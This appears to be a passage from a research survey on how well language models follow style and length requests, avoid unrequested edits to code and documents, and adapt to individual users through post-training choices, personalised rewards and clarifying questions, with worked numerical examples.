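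Models can also apply such words inconsistently. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to set the share of time architects should spend on innovation, varying the request with ten adverbs from "slightly" to "drastically". When the prompt didn't give the current share, requests for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" more time all typically led to 50%. "Drastically" led to 70%, but "moderately" led to only 45%. The model may have read "moderately" as a call for restraint. However, it couldn't judge a slight increase without knowing the current share, so the results from prompts that stated it are more informative.

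From a starting share of 0% or 5%, the stronger adverbs led to shares about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones. From 75%, all ten adverbs typically led to 80%. Smaller steps are sensible when there is less room to increase, but the model could still have distinguished a slight increase from a drastic one. When Tabach asked for an exact percentage, the model set it correctly every time.

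Exact numbers work less well when the model can't simply enter them. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) tested how well GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash could write passages of a set length and reading level. Even with some help from a program that asked again when the length was wrong, they missed the requested length by 7% to 12% on average. Only 21% to 32% of the passages fell within the requested range of reading difficulty. Vague wording can't explain those misses. A likely reason is that reading level depends on averages over the whole passage, which a model can't easily track as it writes.

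Accuracy on length also depends on the size of the request. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 94 words when the limit was 100 and 881 when it was 1,000. GPT-4o averaged 92 and 504, and Grok 4 wrote only 280 words under the higher limit. The study describes these limits as caps, so a short answer may comply, but it would disappoint a user who wanted about 1,000 words.

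### Styles that change together

Newer models also show side effects when users ask for a style. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemma 4 31B, to reply in one of 13 styles, such as friendly, expert or polite. A model judge compared each reply with a neutral one of similar length. In everyday conversation, asking for friendliness made replies less professional in six of the eight models. For Gemma 4 31B, the judge rated the friendly reply as more professional only 16% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

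Asking that model to be "friendly but professional" raised the figure to 61%. Across the side effects that Cho and colleagues chose to correct, naming the affected style in this way moved that style by 28.5 percentage points in the desired direction, but weakened the style the user originally wanted by 13.5 points. Three other methods, which altered the models' internal activity or trained them further, weakened the original style more.

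Some of these shifts may be part of what words like "friendly" mean. Friendly replies contained more words like "wonderful" and "lovely", along with offers of help and good wishes, and a person asked to be friendly would probably write the same way. But a simple overlap in meaning can't fully explain the shifts, because asking for helpful replies made them more outgoing, while asking for outgoing replies made them less helpful. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't show whether a developer would object to a shift.

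Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, avoid part of this ambiguity by stating a level from 0 to 4 for each style. They had a model write a text at each level and measured how closely a judge's ranking of the texts matched the intended order, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect match. For humor in stories, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.81 when humor was the only request, but 0.36 when the prompt also set a fixed level of persuasiveness. Qwen3-14B's score fell only from 0.92 to 0.90, so adding a second style does not always cause a large loss of control over the first, even in fairly small models. But this measure checks only the order of the texts, so a model could score 1 even if all its changes were far too small.

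### Unrequested changes to code and documents

Side effects are easier to identify when the smallest correct edit is known. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 short, working programs and asked models to fix them, so the smallest correct fix was to undo the insertions. They measured the distance between the broken program and the model's version, as a fraction of the code's length, and subtracted the distance between the broken program and the smallest fix, measured the same way. A result above zero means that the model changed more than it needed to.

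Many models changed more code than necessary even when their repairs passed every test. In one case, the fix required changing one line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five and added 60, mostly to guard against problems that the task didn't involve. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting made more than four times as much excess change as Claude Opus 4.7. Some large edits are legitimate alternatives, but when people checked 100 of the largest, they found unnecessary changes in 82% of those they could classify.

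A short instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131. It helped in all 50 combinations of model and setting, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. The equivalent instruction had much less effect in Chang and colleagues' study, probably because making a text harder to read affects nearly every sentence, while a model can fix a bug and copy the remaining code unchanged. Reinforcement learning also worked better for code repair, reducing the excess to 0.050 on kinds of bugs that were not in the training data.

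Small unrequested changes add up when a model edits the same document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this by having models make pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a set of accounts into separate files by category and then merging them again. A program compares the result with the original and gives 100 for a perfect match. The benchmark covers 52 fields, from recipes to crystallography.

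| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |

A mistake in the requested edit lowers the score as much as an unrequested change does, so not all of this loss comes from unrequested changes. The losses also depended on the material, and 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly. Elsewhere, early results predicted later ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but nearly 16 points apart after 20.

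## Does instruction training make models harder to adapt to one person?

In most of the tests so far, the user said what to change. Often, though, a model has to infer a person's tastes from a few examples or remembered facts, and these have to outweigh its tendency to give the answer it would give anyone. Post-training may strengthen that tendency, because it rewards the replies that raters prefer on average and includes many tasks with one right answer.

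### How a small majority becomes a strong default

In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to predict their choices. They then adjust the language model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model, which is the model as it was before post-training. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result for a prompt x and a response y:

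π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

Here r is the reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If one response's reward is Δ higher than another's, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(βΔ).

Suppose 55% of raters prefer a roast chicken dinner to a lentil curry. Under the usual statistical model of such choices, the gap in reward is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the base model suggests the two dishes equally often, the trained model will choose chicken over curry 88% of the time when β is 10 and 98% when β is 20. It will therefore rarely suggest curry unprompted, even though 45% of raters preferred it.

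Raters' own habits can add to this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that raters tend to favor responses that were already likely under the base model, even among equally correct ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. They found that reward models' scores matched the average rating less closely where raters disagreed or where the responses were about equally good. The weaker match for about equally good responses is partly expected, since any correlation tends to shrink when the items differ less.

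A strong default does little harm if a small amount of information about the user can override it.

### Examples that tell the model something new

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt. Some examples draw on a skill the model already has. Given three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", for instance, it can label a fourth the same way any competent reader would. Other examples provide information the model could not have learned in training, such as three menus that a particular person enjoyed. The model then has to consider many possible tastes and adjust its predictions with each example. The paper calls this ability in-context steerability.

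To measure it, they assembled Spectrum Suite, a collection of over 90 tasks from more than 40 sources. Many tasks involve predicting one person's behavior, such as their survey answers or which of two chatbot replies they preferred. Others involve random draws from an unknown distribution. The model reads a description and some examples, then predicts the next output.

The researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt layouts with the instruction-tuned versions and kept the best result, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain a poor score. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly raised it in 7. But on eight tests of ordinary capabilities, it improved results in 8 of 24 comparisons and worsened them in only 2.

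Two of the seven improvements were in predicting a person's chatbot preferences, which is close to what post-training optimises. Even on these tasks, the effect varied between models. On one, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.6% for Gemma but fell from 52.0% to 46.3% for Qwen.

These counts don't measure the size of the losses. On the five multiple-choice tasks that Sorensen and colleagues held out to test their own method, the base models averaged 42.6% accuracy and the instruction-tuned models 42.7%. The harm to accuracy therefore varies by task and is negligible on some.

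### Why overconfidence raises the loss

Accuracy records only whether the model's top choice was right. Sorensen and colleagues also report the loss, which depends on how much probability the model gave to the actual answer:

loss = −log p(yₖ | z, y₀, …, yₖ₋₁)

Here z is the task description, y₀ to yₖ₋₁ are the outputs in the earlier examples, and yₖ is the output to predict. The loss is near zero if the model gave the right answer a probability close to 1, and very large if that probability was close to 0.

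Suppose someone orders meat 60% of the time and a vegetarian dish 40% of the time. A model that gives these options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.85. Both predict meat every time and are right 60% of the time, but the second has a much higher loss whenever the person orders the vegetarian dish.

The results for predicting one person's answers to the World Values Survey show a similar pattern.

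| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruction-tuned | Loss, base | Loss, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.50 | 4.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 1.74 | 4.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.76 |

Instruction tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy by less than two percentage points but nearly tripled its loss. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on these questions rose from 1.5 points to 22. Across all the tasks with a fixed set of answers, instruction tuning raised the loss in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen but in only 11 of 25 for Llama, so the effect depends on how a company trains its models.

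A user who sees only the top answer would not notice most of this overconfidence. Raising the temperature might also correct some of it without changing which answer comes first. Overconfidence matters more when a model has to decide whether to act on a guess or ask the user.

### Training a model to fit many distributions

Spectrum Tuning is a form of post-training meant to preserve in-context steerability. It usually starts from a base model and works as follows:

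1. Choose a task and put its description at the start of the text, but leave it out one time in five.
2. Add the task's examples in random order.
3. Have the model predict each output from everything before it, and calculate the loss on the outputs only. If the description is missing, skip the first output, since the model has no way to know what kind of task it is.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss, go on to the next task, and stop after one pass through the data.

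Suppose the task is to list dinners that one person enjoyed. Before the first example, the model has only this description, so it should spread its probability over all plausible dinners. If the first three examples are curries, it should shift probability toward curries without ruling out other dinners. Shuffling the examples teaches the model that their order doesn't matter. Stopping training after one pass through the data limits memorisation, which would make the model overconfident again.

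On tasks from sources outside the training data, models trained with Spectrum Tuning showed no significant difference in accuracy from their base models in 10 of 15 comparisons, did better in 3 and did worse in 2. On a task about flights, Llama's accuracy fell from 42.0% to 33.4%. Loss improved more consistently, in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On free-text tasks, the tuned models matched their base versions in 28 of 33 comparisons. Spectrum Tuning therefore mainly keeps an ability the base model already has and makes its confidence more accurate.

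Spectrum Tuning had a larger effect on the variety of answers. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 tasks with many valid answers, gave the models only a description of each task, and collected 100 responses to each. The instruction-tuned Gemma produced an average of 6.2 different valid answers, compared with 40.5 after Spectrum Tuning.

Instruction tuning doesn't seem to permanently destroy a model's ability to adapt. Applying Spectrum Tuning to models that were already instruction-tuned reduced their loss on multiple-choice tasks from 2.62 to 1.08 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models. But Spectrum-tuned models were generally worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard capability tests, and they often ignored specific requirements, such as answering in five words.

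### What instruction tuning adds

Base models are poor at satisfying explicit requests, so even one that could in principle adapt to anyone is of little use to someone who just wants to type a request. On the same 22 tasks, base models given only a description produced a valid answer less than 20% of the time, compared with over 70% for instruction-tuned models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), a model judge preferred post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

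Users who can describe their tastes also gain from a model that follows instructions. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how tastes vary from votes on Arena, a website where people compare anonymous responses from two models. They then simulated 100 users and wrote up to four instructions for each, based on the user's strongest style preferences, such as for concise answers or tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 100 prompts with and without these instructions. By these estimates, a user would choose the personalized response over the ordinary one 68% of the time, while a user with average tastes would choose it 49% of the time. Personal instructions helped with all six models tested.

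No humans judged these responses, and the tastes were more about style than substance. Links accounted for 42% of Gemini's gain, and the scoring counted a link as a benefit even if it didn't work. If links counted for nothing, the figure would still be 61%. So large instruction-tuned models can adapt their style to a person when the prompt states that person's tastes. The losses in Spectrum Suite mostly involve tastes that a model has to infer.

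Sufficiently one-sided training can make models less likely to follow even explicit requests. Dierking and colleagues used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one end. On new questions, the models soon chose the trained side by default nearly every time. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt told them to take the opposite view. By the end, there were almost no questions on which Llama could follow instructions for both sides.

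The models had also mostly lost the ability to tell which answer matched the opposing view. When the researchers briefly trained Llama on that recognition task alone, its success at both recognising and following either view rose above 90%, while its default stayed largely the same. This suggests that developers can give a model a firm default without preventing it from following other views. However, the recognition prompts and the prompts to follow a view were worded almost identically, so some of the recovery may come from practice with similar prompts.

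Ordinary post-training is much less one-sided. GPT-4.1 mini had already gone through OpenAI's post-training when the experiment began, and it could still answer from either side.

### Similar answers for everyone

If strong defaults leave little room for variation, many users will get similar answers. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used embeddings to compare the responses. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

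Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same question can be similar simply because they share a topic and a format. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some of the uniformity is real. Of 750 responses from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% still compared time to a river, although time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Neither study collected answers from people, who may well make the same comparison.

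These studies also don't show whether post-training caused the uniformity. Karouzos and colleagues tested this with Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. They measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. One version lost 62% of the base model's variety when it learned to reason by imitating two other models. A version trained on broader examples was 38% below the base model at the same stage of training and lost another 23 percentage points when it learned from pairs of better and worse responses. The final versions kept 38% and 34% of the original variety, respectively. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

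The choice of training data therefore matters a lot. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning can leave outputs more varied than the texts a model is meant to imitate. Some of the lost variety also consisted of wrong answers, so losing it doesn't hurt users. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct solutions to one set of programming problems, just 38% of the drop in variety remained.

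A model that gives every stranger the same answer may still personalise well. For example, it may suggest roast chicken by default but switch to curry for someone who says they like it. None of these studies gave the models any information about a user, so they did not test this.

### Larger and newer models

The largest model Sorensen and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters. Companies rarely release the base versions of their best models, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on those models. The closest evidence is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which covers open models of up to about 72 billion parameters. The models predicted what 208,021 individuals did in psychology experiments from transcripts that included each person's earlier responses.

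Post-trained models made worse predictions than their base versions in almost every comparison. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The effect is still small, but there is no sign that newer models have overcome the problem. Adding facts about the participant, such as age and nationality, made almost no difference to either kind of model.

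Instruction tuning makes models better at predicting some human choices and worse at predicting others. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on people's choices in games. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, and its advantage was greater in larger models. The post-trained models did better on one-round games, on choices between lotteries, and in the first round of the longer games. They seem to capture what people generally do but make less use of how a particular game has gone. *SimBench* (2025) found a related pattern, with instruction-tuned models more accurate on questions where people agree and base models more accurate where they disagree.

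A model that predicts people less accurately may still help them well. Someone who bargains badly, for example, wants an assistant to give good advice rather than copy their mistakes. These studies make it likely that larger models also become less accurate at predicting people, but they don't show how much this worsens the help users receive.

### Reward models for one person

Developers can also replace the averaged reward with one fitted to each user. A method called PAL, which *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes, represents a user's taste as a mixture of K prototypes that all users share:

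a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K, reward(y) = f(y) · a

Each p is a prototype, each w is the user's weight on that prototype, and f(y) is a list of numbers that represents the response y. One prototype might favor brief answers and another detailed ones. For a new user, the system only has to learn the weights, which takes less data than fitting a whole reward model.

Training a separate language model on each user's reward is expensive. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists cheaper options, such as using the reward to guide a shared model as it writes, or generating several responses and choosing the one with the highest reward. Choosing works only if the responses differ in ways the user cares about. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulations, a system given the user's tastes picked from ten Gemini responses, and its pick beat a single Gemini response 61% of the time. Picking from ten different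 models' responses raised this to 65%. Without information about the user's tastes, using different models gave no advantage.

Fitting such rewards to real people is difficult. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs of responses, each with one that met a particular person's criteria and one that avoided them. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right response in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. However, it had no information about the person, so it must have relied on general quality. Human checkers did rate the wrong responses somewhat less helpful, at about 4.4 out of 5 compared with 4.9 for the right ones.

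Giving reward models the person's past questions made them less accurate. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of what the person probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. Reward models fine-tuned on preference data, most of them with methods designed for personalisation, scored only 49% to 68%. But these methods need repeated choices from each person, and the benchmark has only one question per person.

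In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a language model talked with each of 30 participants about why they liked or disliked an AI agent's behavior. A second model then used each conversation to judge new behavior on that participant's behalf, and was 9–12% more accurate than a version without the conversation. This result and the inferred lists in Ma and colleagues' study suggest that a person's reasons improve a reward model more than a bare record of what they did.

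## Can a model find out what a new user wants?

A reward model for one person learns from that person's earlier choices or explanations, but a new user has supplied neither. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physical therapist and a patient with no medical background who both ask for the best way to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail and the patient wants simple steps, but neither says so. The model can give a generic answer, guess what the user wants, or ask.

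### Scoring the fit between an answer and a user

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose et al., 2025) treats the user's wishes as a hidden profile. A response has many attributes, such as its amount of jargon or its use of analogies, and only some of them matter for a given task. For each attribute that matters, the user has a preferred value v and a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The profile depends on both the person and the task, so someone may want technical terms when studying for a medical exam but plain language during their own medical emergency. At every turn, the model either asks about an attribute or gives its answer, which ends the conversation.

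A model judge then gives the response r a grade g from 1 to 5 on each attribute j, depending on how well it matches the preferred value. The alignment score is the weighted average of these grades:

PrefAlign(r) = Σ wⱼ · gⱼ(r, vⱼ)

Suppose the patient weights plain language and reassurance at 0.5 each, while the therapist weights technical detail at 0.9 and a brisk tone at 0.1. The scores below are based on invented grades for three possible answers.

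| Answer | Patient | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and reassuring | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0 |
| Generic | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1 |
| Technical and brisk | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.0 | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.0 |

The generic answer suits neither user especially well, but a wrong guess is much worse. Mistakes on preferences with low weights lower the score only slightly. For example, a technical answer with a reassuring tone would still score 4.6 with the therapist, who cares little about tone. The score doesn't measure whether the medical advice is right, so Li and colleagues measure accuracy separately.

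### What happened when models asked

Li and colleagues took 100 problems from each of ten benchmarks, ranging from competition mathematics to social reasoning, and paired each problem with ten invented people. They tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of them from 2025, under three conditions. In the generic condition, the model saw only the problem. In the asking condition, it was to discover the user's preferences within five turns, and a simulated user answered its questions without volunteering anything. In the informed condition, it received the full profile at the start. The main result is the share of the possible improvement that asking achieved:

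100 × (asking − generic) / (informed − generic)

A model that asks perfectly scores 100, and a negative score means its answers fitted users worse than generic ones did. Scores were negative for 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task, or 29.0%. Each score is an average over many users, so this figure doesn't show how often an individual got a worse answer, although Li and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of attempts that backfired. Six of the 61 negative scores were within one point of zero. Even the best score was only 40.3, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on AIME, a mathematics competition. Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini improved on generic answers in all ten tasks, but never by more than a third of the possible improvement.

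In one failed case, a 70-year-old florist in Hanoi wanted help with a problem about percentages at a school party. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked whether she wanted a step-by-step solution, which its generic answer had already provided, and then asked her to confirm a detail of the problem. Its final answer scored 2.56, compared with 2.82 for the generic answer and 4.06 for an informed answer that explained the problem through flower arranging. Asking therefore lowered the score by 21% of the possible improvement.

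Models asked only about 1.4 to 1.5 questions on average, although they had five turns. Those that asked more tended to fit users better, with a correlation of 0.445. But when Li and colleagues forced models to ask a fixed number of questions, asking more improved the fit in social reasoning and worsened it in mathematics and science, so telling models to ask more doesn't reliably help. Narrow questions also can't cover much of a long profile. The florist had preferences on 23 attributes, and the five most important made up only 27% of the total weight.

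### Why adapting can cost accuracy

Models answered 65.2% of the problems correctly in the generic condition, 61.8% when they knew the user's preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask. Models that already knew the preferences asked no questions, so about two thirds of the total loss came from trying to satisfy the preferences. The effect varied by subject, with accuracy falling by 3.5% in mathematics, including 12.1% on AIME, and rising by 3.1% in social reasoning.

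Li and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics problems makes models rely on a few methods that usually earn a reward. A user's preferences can rule those methods out. For example, one problem was to find every number b below 1,000 that makes 3b + 6 a perfect square and 2b + 7 a perfect cube. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved it with algebra in the generic condition, but got it wrong when it adapted to a user who was uncomfortable with algebra. No experiment compared models with different training, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

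The instructions may also be partly responsible. Before the final answer in the asking condition, the model was told that matching the user's preferences was its "primary goal". A model that follows this instruction may give less attention to being correct. In the florist's case, both solutions were correct, but the personalised one left out the generic one's final check of the result. Solving the problem first and then rewriting the solution might avoid some errors, but it wouldn't work if the solution depended on something the user had never studied, such as calculus.

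### Uncertainty about which preferences matter

A language model decided which attributes were relevant to each problem. To check its choices, three graduate students looked at 20 problems and judged 20 attributes for each, half of which the model had labelled relevant. The students agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.463, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even people who understood the task often disagreed about what a good answer should adapt to.

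Li and colleagues also report that annotators agreed with the majority 61.5% of the time on average. This can't be right, because when three people choose between two options, at least two are always in the majority, so the average can't be below 66.7%. If the figure is instead the share of the model's labels that the majority accepted, it is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The grades are uncertain too. Neither the generic answer nor the personalised one mentioned the florist's life or work, yet the judge gave them 1 and 3 respectively for connecting the problem to the real world. Averaging over a thousand cases should smooth out random errors like this, but it can't correct a profile that contains the wrong attributes. Simulated users may also not behave enough like real ones.

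### Recognising a good answer and noticing clues

Models do better when they know the user and only have to choose an answer. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu et al., 2025) gave models a description of a person and two answers to that person's question, and asked which answer was more suitable. Nine people had judged the pairs, and their majority choice counted as correct. Across 8,298 pairs, the reasoning model o3-mini chose correctly 79.9% of the time and GPT-4.1, an ordinary chat model, 80.0%. Other reasoning models had no advantage either. On the hardest pairs, the best models were right about 70% of the time, but the human judges agreed only moderately on these, so some of the models' errors may be differences of taste.

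This suggests that extra reasoning doesn't help much with judging what suits a person, at least in models from 2024 and early 2025. It doesn't show that the models could write the better answer themselves. When the researchers replaced the description with fragments of the person's past data, the models did about as well as they did with no information.

Users also reveal things without being asked. In a small exploratory test in 2026, the system prompt described the user wrongly, for example as a young child, while the user's messages were about pensions or a disagreement with a spouse over investments. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning sometimes included the observation that the user seemed to be an adult, but its answers still explained finance in terms meant for children. The model adapted more readily to an unexpected level of expertise than to an unexpected age or command of English, possibly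 because an advanced question is itself a request for an advanced answer.

The test is weak evidence. It had only 16 scenarios, of which DeepSeek completed seven, and the simulated users often stated outright what they were meant to imply. The clues also conflicted with a developer's instruction, so a model that kept using childish language may have detected the mismatch and followed the instruction anyway. With a neutral system prompt, a model did infer that it was probably talking to a child.

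### When a question is worth the trouble

Every question takes some of the user's time, and every wrong guess produces a worse answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compare the two costs directly. Let b be the model's beliefs about what the user wants, and V(b) the expected score of the best answer it could give now. The value of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

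where y is a possible reply, p(y) is its probability, and b_y is what the model would believe after hearing it. The model should ask the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise answer.

In the back-pain example, suppose the user is equally likely to be the patient or the therapist. The plain and technical answers would each score 3.0 on average and the generic one 3.3, so the generic answer is the best choice without asking. If one question would reveal who the user is, the model could then score 5.0, so asking would add 1.7 points. If the model is already 90% sure the user is the patient, the plain answer has an expected score of 4.6, and asking would add only 0.4. If the trouble of answering the question is equivalent to losing 0.5 points, the model should ask in the first case but not in the second.

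This calculation requires the model's confidence to be accurate, and instruction tuning often makes it less so. A model that is 95% sure the user is a patient, when the true probability is 50%, would estimate that asking was worth 0.2 points and would not ask. Its plain answer would then average 3.0, which is worse than the generic answer and well below the 4.5 it would have averaged by asking, after the penalty for the question.

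Dong, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probabilities in tasks that included guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses and booking flights. Across 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand. Correctly diagnosing an illness was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, so the same uncertainty justified more questions about an illness.

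An assistant may also learn what a user wants when the user corrects its mistakes. The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the possibility that the user will correct a wrong answer. If corrections are easy, giving an answer can be as informative as asking a question, so the assistant asks fewer questions. This makes sense for a dinner menu, which the user can quickly reject, but not for an email, which can't be corrected once the assistant has sent it.

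They also tested the method on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With some example users in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A version fine-tuned to ask questions asked about five times as many but satisfied 44%. Ordinary reasoning did not replace the explicit calculation. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions about ambiguous requests at any reasoning setting above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suspect that models use the extra reasoning to compose an answer instead of considering whether they need more information.

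People seem to weigh the same things, though not equally. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would respond to requests such as fetching a pot from one of several cupboards or breaking down one of several doors. On a scale of 0 to 100, uncertainty about which cupboard or door was meant raised the rated likelihood of asking by about 20 points. Making the consequences of a mistake worse raised it by only about 4.

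Models can take a user's availability into account if someone tells them. In *LHAW* (2026), the system prompt described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as either ready to answer questions or busy and not to be disturbed. With the available user, the model completed more of its work but gained less from each question. Availability is harder to judge when one person supervises several AI agents, since a question from one can delay an answer to another. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, show that no rule that considers each agent separately can always choose the best question to answer first. In their simulations, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18–31% on average compared with three common rules.

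### Choosing which question to ask

Some answers reveal more than others because preferences tend to go together. Suppose half the people who ask about back pain are clinicians and half are patients. Suppose also that 90% of the clinicians and 20% of the patients want technical terms. If a user says they want technical terms, the probability that they are a clinician rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. If 70% of clinicians and 10% of patients want references to studies, the probability that this user wants them rises from 0.40 to about 0.59, without the model asking about references.

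Bose and colleagues' method, CAPE, first learns from many complete profiles how preferences are related. With a new user, it asks about the attribute whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about what kind of user this is, updates its estimates and repeats. For example, it may ask about humor next if the user strongly favors a conversational tone, or about formal definitions if the user rejects that tone. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile and passes it to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

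They tested CAPE on four of PrefDisco's tasks after removing the most widely shared attributes. The scores are again percentages of the possible improvement over a generic answer.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to ask useful questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
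| Average preferences, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

CAPE did best, but with five questions it scored only 4 to 6 points higher than using the average preferences and asking nothing. Much of what a generic answer lacks is therefore something most of these simulated users want, and a developer could supply it without asking them. Choosing the questions carefully also mattered less than knowing how preferences are related. Random questions closed 21% of the remaining gap to a fully informed answer, compared with 24% for CAPE's choices. All of this requires first collecting complete profiles from many people, and CAPE can ask only about attributes on a fixed list.

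Training a model to ask open questions has worked with real people. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed between one and 15 details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions. Qwen3-8B then questioned a simulated user and wrote a full description, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for the share of missing details it recovered. Training raised that share from 28% to 78% when the model could ask as many questions as there were missing details. When it couldn't ask any, training made almost no difference, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

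The researchers then had 76 people use the original and trained models to reproduce photographs with an image generator, over 456 rounds. The trained model's images came closer to the photographs, and people answered an average of 2.81 questions per round, compared with 4.90 with the original. Each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, so people answered fewer questions partly because each exchange covered more. Even so, the average round took 440 seconds instead of 534. The participants could always answer because they could look at the target photograph throughout, whereas a patient with back pain may not know how much technical detail they want until they have seen an answer with too much.

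## Can a model keep up as a user's wants change?

A model that has learned what a user wants should keep using that knowledge until it is no longer true. Someone who wanted quick dinners in March may enjoy slow cooking by September without mentioning the change.

### Preferences that stay the same

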